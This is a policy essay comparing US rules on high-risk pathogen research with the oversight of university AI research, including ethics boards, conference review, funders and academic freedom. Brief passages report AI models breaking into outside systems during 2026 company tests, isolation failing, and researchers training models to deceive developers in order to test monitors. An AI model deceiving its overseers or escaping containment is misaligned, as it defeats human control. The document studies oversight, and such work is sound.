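The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to replace it and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June, NIH announced that it would suspend or terminate support for projects that met the order's definition of such research. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), an article reposted by the Chinese news site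 Huxiu. That share is surprising for a list meant to prevent catastrophes, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is substantially likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it, ideally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it.

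Scientists have to certify in writing whether their own proposals fall into these categories. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists certify as harmless, and a researcher or a whole university can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding for a false answer. The audits and penalties are sensible because self-assessment alone would let scientists avoid a review by deciding that they don't need one.

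The new policy partly closes the gap that Boston University relied on. Any institution with federal life-science funding must now look for dangerous research that it funds from other sources and report it to its main federal funder once a year. But an annual report may arrive months after the experiment, and the policy only encourages the institution to stop such research. It also encourages, but does not require, laboratories without federal money to follow similar procedures. The government says that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

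The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences leaves computational research mostly unrestricted. It does not prohibit developing models or using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves foreign countries or organizations on a list of concern. The restrictions begin when a scientist proposes to make the designed organism. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported. Monitoring may help officials write a better rule later, but it gives nobody the power to delay the release of a particular model.

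The system is not yet operating. Agencies had 120 days, or until mid-November, to issue detailed guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes with notices from November 16, still shows the flagged NIH research as paused until the agency sets its requirements. Some scientists have therefore waited about 18 months to learn whether they may continue.

### Scientists who warned against their own work

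In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life, even though several of them had worked toward it. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Human immune systems might fail to recognize it, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so it could spread through people, animals and plants.

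Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been using public funding to try to develop a mirror cell. She gave up that goal and helped write the warning. The group recommended that scientists not create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. It did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which might become useful drugs. The July 2026 policy adopted part of this advice by including the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding.

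The response of scientists to the dangers of mirror cells is the best evidence for trusting university researchers. No accident or scandal forced these scientists to act, and some gave up a project that might have made them famous. A company that had spent a billion dollars on mirror cells would probably have found it harder to stop.

But several things made restraint easier than usual. The scientists thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, so no one was about to publish first. They acted together, so giving up the work did not leave the discovery to a rival. They also received credit for the warning, which appeared in a leading journal. An AI researcher who decides not to release a finished model usually has none of these advantages.

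Some of the researchers had assumed that a mirror organism would be harmless because it could not interact with normal life, and they recognized the danger only after consulting specialists in immunology and ecology. Review by people outside a field can therefore help even scientists who are entirely willing to stop dangerous work.

### Oversight that came late and research that waited

Critics of the American system mainly complain that it often acts after the research is finished, as with H5N1, and that it depends on federal money. Lipsitch said after the Boston dispute that the rules should cover any American institution and allow for a review when a risk emerges during a project. Inglesby pointed out that nobody is in charge of scanning published papers for risky work, so an experiment can come to public attention by chance. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University,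 told Zimmer and Mueller that recommendations without "the force of law" would not "add up to anything".

Ebright's view goes too far, since the H5N1 researchers and the mirror-life group both stopped voluntarily. But he is right about people who don't want to stop. In the cases here, the regulator that forced an unwilling university to halt its work was the one backed by law.

Many virologists have the opposite complaint. Ho's laboratory studied how the coronavirus might evolve to resist antibody drugs, and identified mutations that later appeared in Omicron's descendants. Ho told Scientific American that he scaled back the work and did not publish the findings because he worried about how federal officials would see them. The agency had not funded those experiments. Pei-Yong Shi of the University of Texas Medical Branch wanted to study resistance to antiviral drugs that his team was developing,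 but said he could not get clear guidance on which experiments he was allowed to do.

The 2026 policy has revived this complaint. ASM (2026), the professional society for American microbiologists, said the policy defines several categories of research so broadly that stopping them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, still favors strict rules, but said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The difficulty is that the ban depends on whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences", and for most work on a serious disease, two honest reviewers might disagree about that.

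Vague rules have caused both problems, so I would not treat the two complaints as a simple choice between safety and progress. Gillum and Vogel (2022) wrote that agencies and universities were struggling to interpret federal guidance. A confident researcher could decide that a project was exempt and go ahead, while a nervous one could abandon useful work that nobody had prohibited.

Luis Martinez-Sobrido and Chengjin Ye, two virologists in Texas, wanted to do experiments nearly identical to Boston University's, so they asked the federal institute already funding them. The institute and their biosafety committee approved the work on condition that they stop and report at once if the virus became significantly more harmful or grew better in cells. Martinez-Sobrido said his obligations were clear. The case shows that a reviewer can add a useful safeguard without blocking the research, though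 one success isn't enough to establish how long such reviews usually take.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

In both biology and AI, the same knowledge can help and harm, scientists compete to publish it, and nobody can take it back once it is published. A local committee may check that the work is safe for people in the building without considering how others might misuse the results. Reviewing the work at publication is too late in both fields, because by then the researchers have finished it and want credit.

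The biology rules also don't support exempting AI labs simply because they are in universities. American policy on dangerous pathogens reaches universities more reliably than companies, because universities depend on federal grants. New York's AI law instead covers companies and exempts academic research. Both arrangements arose for historical reasons, not because of differences in how dangerous the work is.

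The largest difference between dangerous biology and AI is that work with a dangerous virus depends on physical things regulators can control. They can license the laboratory, register the organism and screen the DNA order. From July 2027, for example, scientists with NIH funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow national screening rules. An AI researcher can modify a published model on rented chips, without a special building or controlled material, and the work looks the same as work on thousands of harmless projects.

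Copies of a model also spread immediately. After Fouchier's paper appeared, a reader still needed a high-containment laboratory and years of training to use it. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a working model within hours, and no order like the CDC's to Texas A&M could reach every copy. Regulators therefore have to act before a model is released, whereas in biology they have several later chances to intervene.

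AI models are in some ways easier to contain and test than viruses. A virus can spread by itself after a single escape, but most stolen models do nothing until someone runs them. Researchers can test a model thousands of times on isolated computers and keep a full record, while nobody can ethically test whether a new virus spreads between people. A safety review of an AI model could therefore rest on better evidence than the H5N1 board had, but only if the isolation works, and it failed in several company tests in 2026.

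Biologists also know more about what to look for, because they have studied deadly natural diseases for centuries. They can list the worst organisms and concentrate on the few laboratories that handle them. AI researchers have no such list, and there are far more AI laboratories. If a university reviewed every AI project as thoroughly as a proposal to enhance bird flu, it would waste most of the reviewers' time.

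The 2026 biology policy does not restrict AI models that design organisms, and the state AI laws do not cover models so small. A university lab can therefore train a model to design viruses and publish the weights without anyone's approval. Federal review would apply only if a scientist with federal funding proposed to make one of the viruses.

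## Who reviews university AI research

Since American rules on dangerous biology don't cover most AI models, people who believe existing checks make new oversight unnecessary must be relying on other reviewers, usually ethics boards, peer reviewers and funders. These reviewers do examine AI research, and some have improved it. But most of them are meant to protect research participants or select good work, not to prevent disasters.

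Five questions help to show whether a body could catch a catastrophic risk:

1. Does it see the work before it starts?
2. Does its remit include catastrophic harm?
3. Does it have the expertise to recognize the danger?
4. Can it stop the work?
5. Does it follow what happens after release?

Even a highly capable committee may never discuss the danger if it isn't responsible for public safety, and it can't stop the research unless it has the power to do so.

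### Ethics boards and the people they protect

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs) because scientists once mistreated the people they studied. In the Tuskegee study, government researchers observed Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. An IRB has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the university. Under the Common Rule, a federal regulation, the board can approve a study, require changes or refuse permission (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). It checks riskier studies at least once a year and can send someone to observe them.

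These powers are strong but cover only research on people. Many IRBs decline to review AI projects because the researchers are studying an algorithm, according to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), which describes a different kind of review at Stanford University. The Common Rule also exempts research that reuses publicly available information about people, so a lab can usually train a language model on text from the web without a full review.

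When a board does review an AI project, under the rule it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A good reason for this limit is that, without it, a board could block a study of drug laws or policing because its members disliked the policies that might follow.

Suppose a lab wants to find out whether a chatbot helps volunteers grow a virus. The university's review board can insist on informed consent, protective equipment and a harmless virus, but it isn't supposed to reject the study on the grounds that the published results might show a terrorist which chatbot to use. If the lab trains a model on viral proteins and involves no volunteers, the board normally has no role.

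Universities could ask their boards to do more than federal law requires, but few do. Bernstein and colleagues cite Microsoft Research as the better example. It has had an ethics program since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on participants.

### Flawed patches for Linux

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could sneak security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Anyone can propose a change (a patch) to the system's core, the kernel, by emailing its maintainers. The researchers sent their patches under false identities, according to the official timeline that Machek (2021), a kernel developer, quoted on the project's mailing list.

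Wu and Lu (2020) explained the experiment in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They found three places where the code was one step away from being exploitable. For each one, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that appeared to fix a small, real bug but supplied the missing step. As soon as a maintainer approved a patch, they revealed the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch, and sent a correct version.

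The researchers did not go to their IRB first because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. After critics objected to a summary of the paper, they asked the board, which decided that the project was not human research. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, scored the paper in the top 5 percent of submissions, according to *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021).

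The Linux developers were much less forgiving. In April 2021, after more suspicious patches arrived from the university, senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked colleagues to stop accepting its work and recheck what they had already accepted. They had to review 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux.

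Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and admitted in their letter to the conference that they had studied the kernel community "without obtaining appropriate consent and approval". Their department at the University of Minnesota also apologized, and called the project "inappropriately designed" in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

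The board decided whether the maintainers counted as research subjects, but not whether the experiment endangered the far larger number of people who use Linux and would have run the flawed code if the researchers' precautions had failed. Those users were not research subjects under any reading of the rule. The community that had received the patches finally imposed a penalty eight months after the experiment.

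### A secret experiment on Reddit

Minnesota's board reviewed the Linux project too late to affect it. An ethics committee at the University of Zurich saw a controversial AI project in advance and had doubts, but had no power to require changes.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the university used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They wanted to measure how persuasive AI could be. They did not tell the forum's users, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics of the person being answered from that person's earlier posts.

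The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators later said that the researchers had also switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

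The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, the team decided not to publish its results, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

The committee's advice shows that university reviewers can recognize a problem with an AI experiment before it starts. An American IRB could also have refused permission, but its job would have been to protect the forum's users, not to consider whether a published method for AI persuasion might help someone manipulate millions of other people.

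### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to consider harms to society that IRBs leave out. Researchers who win a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) cannot receive the money until they complete the review.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, then explain how they will reduce those risks. Early applicants often argued only that a risk was unlikely, so the ESR began to require specific precautions. The institute judges proposals on their merits and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund.

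At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They comment on it and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some proposals at once and asks other applicants to respond. The exchange can continue by email or in a meeting until the panel is satisfied. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

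The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response from all six applicants for large grants and from 10 of the 35 applicants for small ones, or 39 percent of the total. Three of the small projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the review influenced the design of their project, as did 67 percent of those who had to respond to the panel. All were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but the people who ran the ESR also wrote the study, and respondents may have wanted to please them. Some also applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so less sympathetic researchers might have changed their projects less.

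The changes varied in strength. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel worried that schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for use with a teacher in the room. Another team, which was developing sensors to measure stress at work, at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After more discussion, it agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper. Those explanations might influence other researchers, but they would not stop an employer from building a more intrusive version.

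By November 2024, the ESR had considered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to a federal science agency. Reviewers or applicants had raised deliberate misuse as a risk in 61 percent of the projects, second only to bias, at 80 percent. The Stanford Daily reported that the board has also taken requests from researchers who were not required to use it, and has begun to expand beyond HAI. The ESR's recommendation is still one of the selection criteria in Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*.

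One project in the 2024 letter raised a concern close to catastrophic risk. The researchers planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, which could help companies avoid harmful products. While writing their statement, they realized that someone could also use it to find poisons. They promised to publicize the tool's proper uses and monitor its use. The panel urged them to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. The ESR later developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

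A panel of professors can therefore recognize a serious misuse risk early and convince researchers that it matters. But the ESR has gaps that matter for the most dangerous projects. Its first panelists came from fields such as philosophy, medicine, sociology and computer science, and none listed weapons or biosecurity as an interest. The ESR checks on a project through the yearly grant report, so its involvement may end before anyone misuses the result. It also does not automatically see Stanford projects with other funding, just as federal biology officials did not see the coronavirus experiments that Boston University paid for itself.

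### Ethics committees in China

Since December 2023, China has required universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to set up ethics committees if they do ethically sensitive research in fields such as medicine, the life sciences and AI. Each committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organization. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it.

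The committees have a much wider remit than American IRBs. They must review projects that might endanger health, the environment or public order, even if the research doesn't involve people or animals. A university lab that wanted to train a model on dangerous viruses should therefore need approval before it began.

Seven types of project also need a second review by experts from outside the organization. Three of the types involve AI:

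- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilize public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health

The organization's own committee reviews the project first, and a local or national authority then arranges the second review. After approval, the committee must check on these projects at least every six months, rather than once a year as for others. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft ethics rules specifically for AI, which kept the second review for the same three types.

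The list covers some catastrophic risks more clearly than others. An AI system that controlled a power station would probably need the second review. A model that designs viruses does not clearly belong to any of the three AI types. A separate category, for creating new species with major effects on health or the environment, might apply if the lab made a virus the model had designed.

China's other AI rules do little to fill this gap. They mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Developers must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the 2023 rules behind this requirement exempt universities and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it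 to the public in China, though ethics committees may still review their work.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public institute that trained the Intern-S1 models, published a voluntary framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework sets "red lines" for biological threats, hacking and loss of control, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. Few university labs have rules this specific. Even good rules do not amount to oversight, though, when a lab judges its own models.

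It is hard to tell how strictly Chinese universities apply the ethics measures. Committees send their yearly reports to the government, so outsiders cannot easily learn how many AI projects they have changed or refused. Committee members often work for the university whose projects they judge, and may hesitate to block or delay a valuable one. Authorities can punish an organization that skips a review or provides false information.

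### Ethics review at conferences

AI conferences reach researchers in every country, whoever funds their work. Most rely on ordinary reviewers to flag papers that raise ethical concerns. Some then send flagged papers to a separate committee, which might include specialists in privacy, security or philosophy. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that because these specialists see only flagged papers, they will miss some that need closer attention.

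Conferences have rejected very few papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS rejected four in 2020, out of more than 9,000 submissions. In 2021 it rejected one and accepted several others on condition that they were changed (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*). NAACL, a conference on language technology, conditionally accepted seven papers in 2021, then accepted six of them and rejected one. Some of its questions were about whether authors had followed websites' terms of service when collecting data.

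NAACL's program chairs thought the conference's ethics review process was valuable but very difficult to do well. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they wrote that ethics review should, as far as possible, happen before submission, and that a program committee was "not the best group" to ensure ethical standards.

Nishi and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happens after reviewers flag a paper. They studied ICLR because it makes all submissions and reviews public. Flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, or 5.6 percent of that year's submissions. Of the 2,498 papers flagged over those years, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The other 26 percent were presumably accepted, which is close to the conference's overall acceptance rate in 2026. A flag therefore doesn't seem to keep many papers out.

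The researchers then searched for later public versions of the rejected and withdrawn papers, found 446, and compared each one with the original concern.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49 percent |
| Mainly new wording, such as a discussion of possible harm | 153 | 34 percent |
| Changes to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17 percent |

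Some of the 76 made real improvements by removing details that identified people, adding safety tests, restricting access to data or asking an IRB to review the work. Others promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the promises when preparing the rejected paper for a new conference.

In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer could have been mistaken. Most flags concern matters such as privacy, discrimination and research conduct, which have little to do with catastrophes. The figures therefore do not mean that 83 percent of authors ignored a serious danger. Nishi and colleagues also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and these abandoned projects might be the most important effect of flagging.

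Still, authors who don't want to redo finished work can usually submit the paper to another conference, where nobody may know about the objection.

Security researchers have more experience with dangerous findings. When they find a flaw in software, they normally tell the developer and allow time for a fix before publishing. After the Linux case, the conference's organizers announced changes to how they would handle ethical concerns (IEEE S&P, 2021). Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, trace the field's growing interest in ethics partly to that case and partly to an earlier study of internet censorship that critics feared had endangered users in repressive countries. USENIX Security, another leading conference, now requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work in their papers.

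The custom of waiting for a fix before publishing works because software developers can usually repair a flaw. AI researchers could do the same when they find a way around the safeguards of a company's hosted model. Waiting would help much less with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Conditions on research money

Funders are better placed than conferences to review research, because they see a proposal while it is still easy to change. The European Union's Horizon 2020 program ran until 2020 and reviewed the ethics of every proposal it was considering for funding. Applicants completed a checklist that included questions on the misuse of results. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, two or more independent experts then examined proposals that needed a closer look. The most complex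 cases went on to a fuller assessment. The EU's current research program has kept this kind of review.

American funders have been slower. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed the National Science Foundation to consider ethical, social, safety and security risks when it chooses projects. Two years later, NSF was still asking the public for ideas on how to do so. Other federal agencies seem to promote AI but rarely use grant conditions to control its later use, according to an analysis by Bateyko and Levy that Lavinda cites. The analysis covered more than 40,000 federal funding notices and looked closely at the 407 that mentioned AI.

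Funders have paid more attention to AI models for biology, though mostly through voluntary commitments. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice when their work with AI and pathogens might be open to misuse. It says its funding terms also cover misuse, but *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) found no further details of how it applies them. Several other funders have joined a compact run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and agreed to review biological risks before awarding money. As of June 2026, the compact's guidance for these reviews did not yet apply to work done only on computers.

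As in biology, a funder's review can miss ideas that come after the grant. A lab might be funded to predict which proteins bind to each other, then discover that the same model works well on viruses. Unless the funder asks for an update before release, it may first learn about the new use from the published paper.

### Conditions on computing power and models

The managers of public supercomputers decide which projects get time on them, and some already forbid weapons work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, for example, bars users of its supercomputers from working with information on the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

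A ban like this is useful, but it mainly addresses the user's intentions. A professor might train a general model of viral evolution without intending to design a weapon, but someone else might use the model to help design one. To catch that risk, the center would need specialists to assess what the finished model could do and who would have access to it. The center would also miss the many smaller projects that labs run on their own chips.

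AI companies that offer models over the internet come closest to monitoring for catastrophic misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI ban using their models to develop biological or chemical weapons. They employ specialists in these dangers and can see what a researcher does during a project, not only what the proposal said.

But a company sees only the part of a project that uses its model. A lab might use a hosted chatbot to write the code for a virus-design model, then train and release that model elsewhere. If the code looks like ordinary biology software, the company may see nothing unusual. A company also has reasons to keep customers and may restrict research that embarrasses it, so it is not an ideal judge of what universities should do.

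Lavinda found that seven of ten programs that give researchers free access to models reported no measure of how the researchers had used the models or what they had achieved. Some programs counted awards, but that does not measure use or achievement.

The university may also review the research, but its review doesn't necessarily consider danger. Lavinda won access to a company's model for a research team at an American university whose policy required approval even for free AI tools. Lavinda asked the technology office whether the planned use was allowed and received a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive answer. This is only one case, and the office may have been working on the request. But it shows how a university can delay a harmless project without anyone asking whether it is safe.

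### The protein designers' promises

In March 2024, a group of scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments that nearly 200 scientists have now signed. The group included David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry later that year. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm and to order synthetic DNA only from companies that screen for dangerous sequences. They also argued that the benefits of current protein-design tools far outweighed the potential for harm.

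The promise about DNA is the strongest because it is specific and anyone can check a lab's suppliers. It also helps when a design is about to become a physical substance. A promise to avoid harmful research is much harder to enforce because each scientist decides what counts as harmful. The signatories have expertise that many ethics boards lack, but they have no committee that can order one of them to stop.

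The commitments do not seem to have made safeguards common. Epoch AI's survey of biological models covered releases after the commitments and found very few safeguards. The survey did not compare signatories with other scientists, so the signatories may still be more careful than their colleagues.

Hanke and colleagues want experts to review risky biological models before anyone trains them, which biosafety committees generally do not do.

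### Plans changed, but no disaster tested

Reviewers have shown they can spot harm to participants and persuade researchers to change their plans. Zurich's committee identified the main problems with the Reddit study in advance. Stanford's panel influenced more than half of the projects in its survey, by the researchers' own account, and pressed the developers of a toxicity model to take misuse more seriously. The Stanford panel's work is evidence for the premise that existing checks work, but it depended on a requirement that one institute attached to its own grants, and most university AI labs never go through a similar review.

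It is hard to find an AI project that any of these bodies stopped because it might cause a catastrophe, but this is limited evidence against them. IRBs rarely publicize refusals, Chinese committees report to the government, and Stanford's 2024 letter does not say how many projects the ESR opposed. A researcher who drops a dangerous idea after a private conversation also leaves no public record. Perhaps, too, few projects have deserved to be stopped.

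Most of these reviewers have not been asked to look for catastrophic risks. Federal rules steer IRBs away from the long-range effects of research, conferences ask reviewers to help with finished papers, and computing centers mainly want to choose good science. These reviewers might do well if universities gave them the right experts and enough authority. But they can't be relied on to catch dangers they haven't been asked to look for, which weakens the claim by defenders of the exemption that existing checks already catch what is dangerous.

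| Body | Sees work before it starts? | Remit includes catastrophic harm? | Has the expertise? | Can stop the work? | Follows it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American IRBs | Yes, if it studies people | No | Mainly on harm to participants | Yes, if it studies people | No |
| Stanford's ESR | Yes, for certain grants | Yes, as harm to society | Partly | Only if the funder agrees | Only through grant reports |
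| Chinese ethics committees | Yes, for sensitive research | Partly | Varies | Yes | Mainly while the project runs |
| Conference reviewers | No | Rarely considered | Varies | No, only publication | No |
| Research funders | Yes | Some consider misuse | Some use outside experts | Can withhold their own money | Rarely |
| Public computing centers | Yes, for work on their machines | Some ban weapons work | Mainly in science and computing | Yes, on their machines | No |
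| Providers of hosted models | Usually only once it starts | Yes | Yes, at the largest companies | Can withdraw their own model | Only use of their own model |
| Protein designers' commitments | Yes, but scientists judge themselves | Yes | Yes | No | No formal system |

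## The cost of oversight and the alternatives to exemption

Existing reviewers rarely look for catastrophic risk, so legislators who want it checked would have to assign that task to them or create new reviewers. Defenders of the exemption can argue that the burden on university research would outweigh the gain in safety, which is probably true of a full review of every project. Their argument is much weaker against a short screening form that sends a few projects to experts, which might cost an eighth as much as full review.

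### Academic freedom and the First Amendment

Defenders of academic freedom argue that scholars should be able to choose their questions and publish their answers without official permission. The US Constitution gives this argument some force. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license. Bernstein sued, and a federal court accepted that the code was a form of speech.

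Mark and Scher (2025), who work for AI safety organizations and favor restrictions on dangerous models, consider what this case might mean for AI in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers the algorithms that researchers write, read and teach, but not a model's weights, because people don't discuss trillions of parameters one at a time and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person. But no court has settled the question, and the Snuffle case left no binding precedent. A professor could answer that publishing weights is how AI researchers show one another their results.

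If officials barred a professor from publishing a paper, they would have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing system for releasing models. This is a good reason to aim oversight at models and experiments instead of papers, but not a reason to exempt universities, because the Constitution would protect a professor's paper even if the statute never mentioned professors. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules have to cover powerful models from universities as well as companies.

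Academic freedom has also never obliged scientists to publish everything. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and others voluntarily withheld nuclear research around the start of the Second World War. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists had wrongly concluded that it would not and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

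A more practical worry is that officials could use a safety review to obstruct research they dislike, or draw the rules too broadly. This worry is reasonable, because the American pause on dangerous biology research affected many tuberculosis projects. Legislators could reduce both risks with narrow criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal.

### Paperwork and delay

Small research groups can't meet the requirements that legislators write for large companies. According to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, researchers who lose their exemption must comply with the same rules as Meta or Google. For systems that the Act considers high-risk, these include managing risks throughout the system's life, even after the paper comes out. A draft code of practice for general-purpose models ran to about 50 pages. The largest fines under the Act reach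 €35 million, and some penalties can apply to universities. A lab could hardly comply if its only expert on a model had just graduated. The European Commission's assessment of the Act's likely effects did not cover academic research.

A lighter review could also become heavier over time, as many researchers think has happened with IRBs. IFP, an American think tank that wants to speed up science, described a rare-disease study that used only stored samples. Approval took two and a half years, mostly because the university made the researchers work through its overstretched application writer. An independent board that saw an anonymous description said it would almost certainly have exempted the study in about seven days, for a fee of $1,105.

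IFP chose that extreme case to support its proposal to let researchers pick their own board. More typical figures vary widely. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from the first planning call to approval by a central board was 216 days. But Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one project through 14 boards and found that approval took an average of 14 days. The researchers had taken 45 days to submit their applications, perhaps because they found the rules unclear.

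Some researchers give up or change their plans because of review. *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance* reports an online survey of British health researchers in which 300 comments concerned delays and 73 said that the review process had deterred, restricted or changed research. One respondent ran out of funding while waiting for data. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so it doesn't measure how common these problems are. Most researchers don't seem to want to abolish review. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, noted that many strongly support it but object to burdens that do nothing to protect participants.

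The fees are modest by comparison. Relias Media's *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* reports that small boards spent $2,781 on each action, medium-sized boards $416 and large ones $187. These figures are about 20 years old. A more recent *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Review Fee Schedule* from the hospital group Saint Luke's listed $3,500 for an initial review by the full board and $1,750 for a simpler one. Applicants' time costs money too. Staff at the University of Michigan's Rogel Cancer Center spent nearly nine hours on a standard application to change a trial's protocol.

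Comparable figures for biosafety committees are hard to find. The clearest recent burden in biology was the long wait while the federal government rewrote its rules.

The evidence from ethics boards supports part of the premise that oversight burdens research. Review can be slow and inconsistent, and IFP notes that nobody has measured how much harm it prevents. But much of the delay comes from duplication and confusion, which universities can reduce. In a trial of flu vaccines, hospitals that accepted a shared board's decision had approval in 81 days, compared with 121 for the site that didn't. Universities could share a board for AI, which would also give it enough cases to learn from.

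### Research on dangerous behavior

Some safety researchers have to create the behavior they want to prevent. They might train a small model to deceive its developers, then test whether a monitoring tool detects the deception. A reviewer unfamiliar with the field could block the experiment because it sounded alarming. Even an approval might come too late, because a company can replace its models in less than 216 days.

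Legislators can protect this work without exempting the people who do it. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, a model's deception is not a reportable incident if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. A developer also does not "deploy" a model by giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate it. These exceptions depend on what the researchers are doing, so they apply equally to universities and companies.

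An experiment with a good purpose can still be dangerous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026 while the companies were testing them. A sensible reviewer would ask how the lab has isolated the model and who would notice if it got out. A well-prepared lab could answer in a few minutes, and a lab that couldn't would learn that its precautions had a gap.

### Independent critics and safe harbors

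The strongest argument about the burden of oversight is that a badly designed safety rule could make everyone less safe. University researchers find many of the faults in companies' models. If oversight drove these researchers away, the public would have to rely more on what companies say about themselves.

But companies can obstruct their critics whether or not a law exempts universities. In March 2024, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, reported that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibited research into their models' safety flaws. A researcher who tried to make a chatbot give dangerous advice could lose their account or even be sued. Losing an account can end several unrelated projects, so the threat alone may deter researchers.

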